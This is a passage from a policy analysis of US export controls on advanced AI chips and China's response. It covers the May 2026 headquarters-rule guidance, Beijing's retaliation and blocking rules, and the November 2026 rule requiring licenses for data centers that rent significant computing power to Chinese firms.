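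The quoted answer could apply to almost any US chip control. The spokesperson did not mention overseas subsidiaries, licenses or Nvidia, or say whether Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips abroad. CGTN (2026), a state-owned English-language broadcaster, added that context in its report. The spokesperson also did not argue that the United States lacks authority over sales in other countries, although that is the most obvious objection to the headquarters rule.

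China had responded more forcefully to several earlier controls:

| US action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| First AI chip controls, October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 |
| Expanded controls, including the headquarters rule, October 2023 | License requirement for graphite exports, announced three days later |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 additions to the Entity List, December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, announced the next day |
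| Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, May 2025 | Threat of legal action against anyone who helped enforce it |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Wider export controls on rare earths, announced ten days later |
| Guidance on Chinese companies' overseas units, May 2026 | Criticism only |

Beijing did not always describe these steps as retaliation, and it had probably prepared some of them in advance. The May 2025 case is the closest comparison, because BIS also issued guidance then without amending its rules. But that guidance threatened China's own chip industry by warning companies against using Huawei's chips. The May 2026 notice affected only purchases of chips subject to US controls.

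### Retaliation over a different list

The ministry was willing to threaten retaliation when it objected strongly enough to a US measure. On June 8, 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly restricts the department's own purchasing and does not require licenses for chips. Five days later, the ministry threatened "resolute and forceful" countermeasures, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026).

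On June 22, China's commerce and finance ministries restricted 56 American entities, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). They put ten on an export control list and imposed government procurement measures on the other 46. The law firm calls this a likely response to the Defense Department's list. On June 25, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) confirmed that connection for the ten entities on the export control list. It did not cite the chip guidance as a reason.

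### The trade truce

The two governments were also trying to preserve a truce. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, both countries suspended some tariffs for a year, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls. At a second summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. The Council on Foreign Relations takes that phrase to mean that the board would not discuss the hardest subjects, including advanced chips and export controls.

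Beijing seems to have accepted this arrangement. According to the Atlantic Council, China reportedly did not raise chip controls at the May summit. Kenton Thibaut, an analyst there, thinks China tolerates existing restrictions partly because it expects Washington to avoid sudden, sweeping new ones. By that reasoning, the May 31 notice was easy to tolerate, because BIS presented it as a restatement of a 2023 rule. At the June 4 press conference, the ministry's spokesperson praised a planned framework for reciprocal tariff cuts as "a correct step" by the United States.

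The truce can't fully explain the mild response, though, since it was also in force on June 22, when China retaliated over the military list. A more important reason was probably that the Pentagon had publicly given three of China's best-known companies a new label, while BIS had named no one. Beijing also had its own reasons for not wanting Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia.

### Can Washington regulate a sale in Malaysia?

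The Chinese government uses the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for laws that one country applies to conduct in another. The law firm Fangda Partners writes that expanded export controls and similar measures now often target Chinese companies that have little or no legitimate connection to the country imposing the measures. When a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers to Alibaba's Malaysian unit, for example, the seller, the buyer and the place of delivery are all outside the United States.

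The US position, based on the foreign direct product rule, is that its jurisdiction comes from the product's link to American technology. On this view, Washington is setting conditions on what sellers may do with such products, including conditions based on where the buyer is headquartered, rather than regulating Alibaba. BIS did not make this argument in the May notice, but the regulations rest on it.

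Governments were disputing whether that is enough under international law decades before China raised the question. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the grounds that they used American technology. The European Community answered that goods and technology have no nationality, so their origin gives a state no authority over whoever holds them abroad. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November without settling the legal question.

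The headquarters rule treats a Chinese company's subsidiary as Chinese even if it is registered in Malaysia. But international law normally gives a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so Malaysia arguably has a better claim than China to object on the subsidiary's behalf. Malaysia has instead told its data centers to follow the American rules.

China weakened its objection in October 2025, when it announced rare-earth controls based on much the same theory as the US controls. They would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licenses for certain products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or processing technology. Beijing suspended those controls under the truce but did not give up the principle. CTILS's commentary *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) says that regulations China adopted in April 2026 expressly affirm the country's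 extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. Both governments therefore claim some power to regulate trade between foreigners, and they disagree mainly about when such a claim is justified.

### A legal weapon that Beijing has not used against the rule

The same April regulations, known as Decree 835, give Beijing a way to act on its objection. The legal department of the State Council, China's cabinet, can identify a foreign measure as improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to the State Council, no organization or individual may then enforce the measure or help enforce it, and Chinese citizens and organizations affected by it may sue anyone who does.

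China's new blocking and supply chain regulations could put a server maker at legal risk whether or not it follows the US headquarters rule. If it refused to ship Blackwell racks to Alibaba's Malaysian unit without a US license, Alibaba might sue it in a Chinese court for obeying the American rule. If it shipped the racks without a license, BIS could fine it or cut off its supply of chips. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns multinational companies about such conflicts. A manufacturer with factories or customers in China would have the most to lose from a judgment there.

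The commerce ministry issued a first blocking order after the decree, but it concerned US sanctions, not chip controls, according to Reed Smith. Beijing does not appear to have used the decree against the headquarters rule by early December 2026. Doing so would probably not get Chinese companies many chips, because sellers depend on Nvidia and American technology and would have good reason to give up their Chinese customers instead.

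### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying American chips even as it protested American restrictions. In July 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then pressed companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that the government had ordered state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

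Beijing took a similar approach to the H200 after Washington opened direct sales in January 2026. Reuters reported that month that Chinese officials had told technology companies to buy the chip only when necessary, and that customs officers had been turning it away. In early March, the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for Chinese orders still needed Beijing's approval. The sources for May are weaker. Epinova, a little-known research publisher, refers to reports that around ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had not yet received the chips. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that China had not approved shipments that Washington had cleared.

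Those H200s have about as much computing power as 100,000 Blackwell chips, so Beijing may have been holding back as much computing power at home as Chinese companies were gaining abroad through the supposed gap. Thibaut says policymakers are deliberately accepting "short-term pain" from less capable domestic chips in the hope of becoming less vulnerable to American controls.

This policy weakens the ministry's complaint that US controls harm Chinese companies, because Beijing was denying some of the same companies a chip they wanted. The legal objection is still consistent, since a government can restrict imports into its own territory and dispute another government's right to restrict sales in a third country. Beijing may also want foreign chips to remain available while it decides how many to let in.

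The import limits also made overseas data centers more valuable. A company that could not get enough Nvidia chips in China could still use them in Malaysia, where Chinese customs had no authority. Its Malaysian unit needed a US license to buy Blackwell servers, so renting them was still easier.

### What the companies did

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent do not appear to have announced any change in their overseas plans because of the guidance. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a company that had never bought chips through the supposed gap had nothing to change, and one that had would not want to draw BIS's attention to its purchases. By the second week of June, Alibaba and Tencent were also dealing with the Pentagon's list. The Megaspeed records date from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show how companies responded to the guidance.

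Many people predicted that the guidance would push companies toward Chinese chips. Two days after the notice, *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), an article on the website of CCPIT, a state-backed trade promotion body, quoted Chinese experts who said the measures would hurt American companies and speed up the development of China's own technology. The experts could not have known this so soon, and Chinese officials and researchers have said much the same about earlier controls.

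No public data show whether the guidance led Chinese companies to use more domestic chips. They were already using many. Before the guidance, ChinaTalk estimated that chips made in China provided about a third of the computing power available to the country. Showing that the guidance increased that share would require figures on companies' orders or installations before and after May 31. Even with those figures, the guidance's effect would be hard to separate from the effect of Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips, which had begun the previous year.

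Companies also could not easily replace Nvidia servers in Malaysia with Huawei servers. In May 2025, BIS had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate General Prohibition 10, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without a license. A Malaysian data center that depends on American suppliers would be reluctant to take that risk. A Chinese company switching to domestic chips would therefore probably have to run more of its work in China.

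Supply is another constraint. Some Chinese chip designers relied on TSMC until November 2026, when it stopped affected production because of the November rule, not the May guidance. This change may increase demand for China's own factories, but it also reduces the short-term supply of Chinese-designed chips.

### The response to the November 2026 rule

Both Chinese ministries that commented on the November rule used stronger language than the commerce ministry had in June. On November 17, the day after BIS made the rule public, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo said China would take the steps necessary to protect its interests.

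The commerce ministry made a more explicit threat that evening. It accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It said China "will take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on continuing, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

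The sharper tone fits Thibaut's account of what Beijing was willing to tolerate. BIS could describe the May guidance as an old rule, but in November it openly added restrictions on renting and required licenses for most buyers in five more countries. It did so three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were friendly in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

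China does not appear to have followed the threat with a countermeasure by December 5, and it had reason to wait. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September the US and China extended their trade agreement by only two months past its November expiry. They therefore have to negotiate again by January 2027, when Beijing could offer rare-earth supplies or purchases of American goods in return for changes to the chip rule.

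## Could Chinese companies still rent the chips abroad?

For almost six months after the May 31 notice, Chinese companies could still rent advanced AI chips in other countries without anyone needing a US license. Since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States has needed a US license to rent more than a few hundred Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

### Why the May guidance did not cover tenants

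The headquarters rule covers companies that receive chips. A company that rents a server over a network receives only the output of its computations. The server stays with the data center, and BIS asked only whether the data center was an acceptable recipient.

According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS first took this position in January 2009, when it concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly reasoned that a company was not exporting software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download the program and received no code or license key. A data center could therefore give remote access to customers who would have needed a license to receive the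 chips themselves.

BIS asked the public in October 2023 whether to change this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended against controls on American cloud companies' Chinese customers in its *comment on advanced computing chips rule*. CSET thought the headquarters rule had already dealt with the most worrying case, a Chinese cloud provider with its own data centers abroad. It also expected few Chinese companies to look for controlled chips in American clouds while the chips they could get at home were nearly as good. The chips available in China were no longer close by early 2025. The best Nvidia chip on legal sale there was the H20, and a B200 has about 15 times its TPP.

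### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is the best-known renter. Under the arrangement reported in early 2026, Aolani Cloud of Singapore would own and operate hardware in Malaysia worth more than $2.5 billion, containing about 36,000 B200 chips, and ByteDance would pay to use the chips.

BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for deliveries in Malaysia to a Singapore company, and Nvidia did not object to them. Nvidia said the export rules deliberately allow cloud companies to build and run data centers outside the restricted countries. It also said its compliance staff vet those companies before they receive chips. If ByteDance's own Singapore unit had ordered the same servers for the same building, the seller would have needed a license.

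Critics thought this distinction defeated the purpose of the controls. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican who sponsored the remote access bill the House passed, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

Supporters and critics of allowing rentals disagree partly about what a Chinese company can keep when the lease ends. A data center owner can cut off a customer that breaks the contract, and the chips stay in a country where American officials can ask to inspect them. American companies also earn money that might otherwise go to Huawei. But a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished model to Beijing and keep it after the lease ends. Renting is nearly as good as owning for training, so the critics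 have the stronger argument there. The case for allowing rentals is better for services that need chips every day, because the data center owner can stop those services by cutting off access.

### How much do they rent?

The main public estimate of Chinese companies' remote access to chips is Zakaria's, which has a median of 1,026,000 H100 equivalents and an upper end of about 1.8 million. The estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad, so the amount they rent from others is smaller.

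The two largest documented arrangements make Zakaria's median look plausible. The Aolani chips would equal about 90,000 H100s. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex paid Megaspeed for systems that may contain up to 76,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 190,000 H100s. Together, the two arrangements would account for 27 percent of the median if the operators installed all the machines and Chinese companies used them all. To reach the median, all other tenants combined would have to rent two or three times as much, which is believable but hard to check.

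BIS has not offered a better figure. It did not quantify the rentals when it announced its new rule in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### Who wrote the November rule

BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. BIS said in the press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

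The Associated Press linked the timing to the Megaspeed scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over the company, and suggested Lutnick may have delayed restricting it to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the decision to issue it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported beforehand that Commerce was completing the rule and could use it to answer its critics. BIS had also been moving toward such a rule since January 2026, when it made exporters of H200s to China list certain remote users.

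The document is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology, but the chips are the same.

### What the new section requires

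The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if the seller has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It covers paragraph a and paragraph b chips, the machines that contain them, and related software and technology.

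This is a control on end use, so it applies even if the data center has no Chinese owners. It also applies in every country, including Japan and Germany. Johnson's article describes the restriction too narrowly, as one on data centers in embargoed countries. The customer test is the same as in the headquarters rule, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary counts as a Chinese customer. A Chinese company that rents through a Malaysian broker would count too, because BIS included "direct or indirect" access.

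BIS has no general power over cloud services, so it had to attach the control to movements of chips. New servers have to be shipped, so the control applies to them directly. It can also apply to servers that are already running, because the EAR count a change of use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the machine. Suppose a data center in Johor bought 2,000 Blackwell chips for Malaysian banks and later signs ByteDance as a tenant. The new contract changes what the chips are for, so the data center needs a license before serving ByteDance. Morrison Foerster notes that this is true even if the data center's owner took no part in the original sale.

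The section also bars sellers from using the *de minimis* rule if they know of the prohibited use. Under that rule, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content normally falls outside the EAR.

Chinese companies that rent chips still have one advantage over those that buy them, because BIS reviews license applications under § 744.24 case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. Whether Chinese companies can rent those chips will depend on how BIS decides the applications, and too little time has passed since November 19 to tell whether it grants many.

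### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To find how many chips that allows, one divides it by the TPP of a single chip:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, in 72-chip racks | about 40,000 | 300 |
| AMD MI350X | about 36,800 | 326 |
| Blackwell B200, standard version | about 36,000 | 333 |
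| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 757 |

A data center could therefore rent out at most four full Blackwell racks, which hold 288 chips in total. At the price in Apex's order from Megaspeed, four racks cost about $14 million. Aolani's 36,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the threshold.

A tenant at the limit could still repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing power, so the limit mostly leaves room for smaller models, experiments and ordinary business use.

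To stop operators from staying under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several sites, BIS requires them to add up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites in Johor with 200 Blackwell chips each would exceed the limit if they worked as one system, but not if they were separate.

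Spreading large rentals this way would be impractical. ByteDance would need 108 unlinked data centers to match the computing power of Aolani's cluster, and it could not train one model across them without linking them. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects in total.

How much a data center could rent without a license depends heavily on whether all its Chinese customers share one allowance. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster writes of access for "companies". A data center with ten unrelated Chinese customers could rent 300 chips to each without a license if they had separate allowances, but only 30 to each if they shared one. BIS's use of "aggregate" fits a shared allowance slightly better, and a cautious operator would add all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold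 and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments.

### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not require a license for chips that run commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos a user sees. BIS gives the systems of online retailers and social media companies as examples and says they do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exception applies only if customers use the access exclusively for this purpose, and it comes with reporting duties.

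The exception is valuable to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations, and to Alibaba for its shopping sites. It would not cover a cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night. A company renting out chips may struggle to detect such mixed use, since it normally does not read its customers' code or data. It could compare usage patterns or add audit rights to the contract, but much will depend on what the customer tells it.

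### Data centers that already had Chinese tenants

A data center that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out has no change of use to report. Under a separate BIS provision, § 744.24(b)(3), a data center that wants to continue the service must get a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

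The deadline is tight because the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. If BIS takes 62 days to process an application, its average in 2025, an operator that applies after December 17, 2026, will miss the deadline. These applications may take longer, because BIS has no precedents for them and many operators will presumably apply at about the same time.

The penalty is also unusual, because in the passage on existing services BIS warns of future restrictions rather than fines. For a company like Aolani, such restrictions could mean losing access to new Nvidia chips and spare parts. BIS may have chosen this wording because an ordinary violation could be hard to prove. An operator that keeps its servers running for the same tenant has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect.

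In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The 2009 and 2014 opinions give lawyers good grounds to contest any claim that ordinary rentals needed a license before November 2026. Also, if BIS's controls had already covered rentals, it would not have needed to extend them through § 744.24.

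BIS might have a better case against arrangements that only looked like rentals. If a data center operator bought a whole cluster at the request of one Chinese company, which paid for it in advance and took a claim on the equipment, the servers were arguably "for" that company. The license requirement in the headquarters rule would then have applied to the original sale. Apex's dealings with Megaspeed have some of these features. But such a case would depend on the terms of the particular contract, and would not mean that ordinary cloud customers count as buyers of chips.

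### Licenses for five more countries

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

This requirement depends on the destination, so it covers buyers with no connection to China. The Malaysian bank that needed no license to buy a Blackwell rack in the summer of 2026 now needs one. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the seller files the necessary reports, which Stan says are monthly. The Bureau of Industry and Security has posted reporting instructions and warns that they may change.

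The exclusion does not free American cloud companies from § 744.24. Suppose an operator wants to install 1,000 Blackwell chips, for use either by local customers or entirely by ByteDance. ByteDance will not use them for recommendations:

| Operator and location | License needed for local customers? | License needed for ByteDance? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | No, with reports | Yes |
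| Japanese company in Japan | No | Yes |
| American company in Virginia | No | Apparently not |

The last row follows from how BIS designed the control. Delivering a chip to a data center in Virginia is not an export, and BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas" data centers. So a Chinese company can apparently still rent a large cluster in the United States without an export license, although it could not rent the same cluster in Tokyo. BIS may consider this less dangerous because American authorities can inspect the data center and order it to stop.

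BIS also warned the governments of third countries that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or Entity List designations for the foreign companies involved.

### Where is the headquarters rule now?

In November, BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which it had cited in May as the basis for the headquarters rule. BIS now uses that paragraph for named destinations, including the five new countries.

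But BIS says sellers still need a license to supply advanced chips for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. The legal basis is very probably § 744.23(a)(3) again, as in 2023. BIS says it has rescinded the worldwide requirement along with "other regulatory changes" from the AI Diffusion Rule, which included removing paragraph a chips from § 744.23.

The main consequence for sellers would be the return of the "knowledge" condition. But in Malaysia and Singapore, where most of the disputed sales would have taken place, a seller now needs a license for a Chinese subsidiary on two separate grounds, the destination and the customer's parent. A server maker deceived about the parent would still risk a violation if it shipped to Malaysia without a license, because the first requirement depends only on the destination.

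BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the May 2026 guidance, but little of it matters for new sales now that most of the AI Diffusion Rule is gone. The guidance remains BIS's official position on sales between May 2025 and November 2026, so it would matter in a case over one of those sales.

The May guidance lets "bona fide" data center operators keep using chips they already have, but the November rule appears to limit that permission. A Chinese company's own data center in Johor presumably provides computing power to its parent in Beijing, so the 90-day deadline would apply if it has more than about 300 Blackwell chips. The May permission may not protect such an operator after February 17.

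### Reactions in Southeast Asia and the industry

Singapore responded on the day BIS released the rule. A government spokesperson called the country a trusted business hub and said it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Singapore did not reject the rule and said it was reviewing the details with US authorities. The government had also confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, the Associated Press reports.

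Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021 (AsiaOne). Its trade minister, Johari, told operators to comply but also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what they mean for data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Companies also found the requirements unclear, and *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reported a call to give them better guidance and support.

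Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating than Johari. On December 1 he said Malaysia would accept the American rule for American companies but not limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His description does not match the November rule, which exempts American companies from the new license for Malaysia and covers nearly everyone else. It better fits Trump's separate plan to restrict American companies' data centers abroad, and Anwar may have had both measures in mind. Malaysia cannot give a Chinese or Japanese investor access to Nvidia chips if the seller needs a US license and does not get one.

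The governments of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil appear to have said little in public by early December. Nvidia and the main chip industry associations do not appear to have published detailed positions on the rule. They may be waiting to make their arguments in the formal comments, or may not want to oppose a popular rule while Congress is investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed.

Companies and governments can send comments until January 19, 2027. BIS can then change the threshold, the list of countries or the treatment of linked data centers, but it has no deadline. Existing data centers need their licenses by February 17, only 29 days after the comment period ends, so most will have to apply under the rule as it stands.
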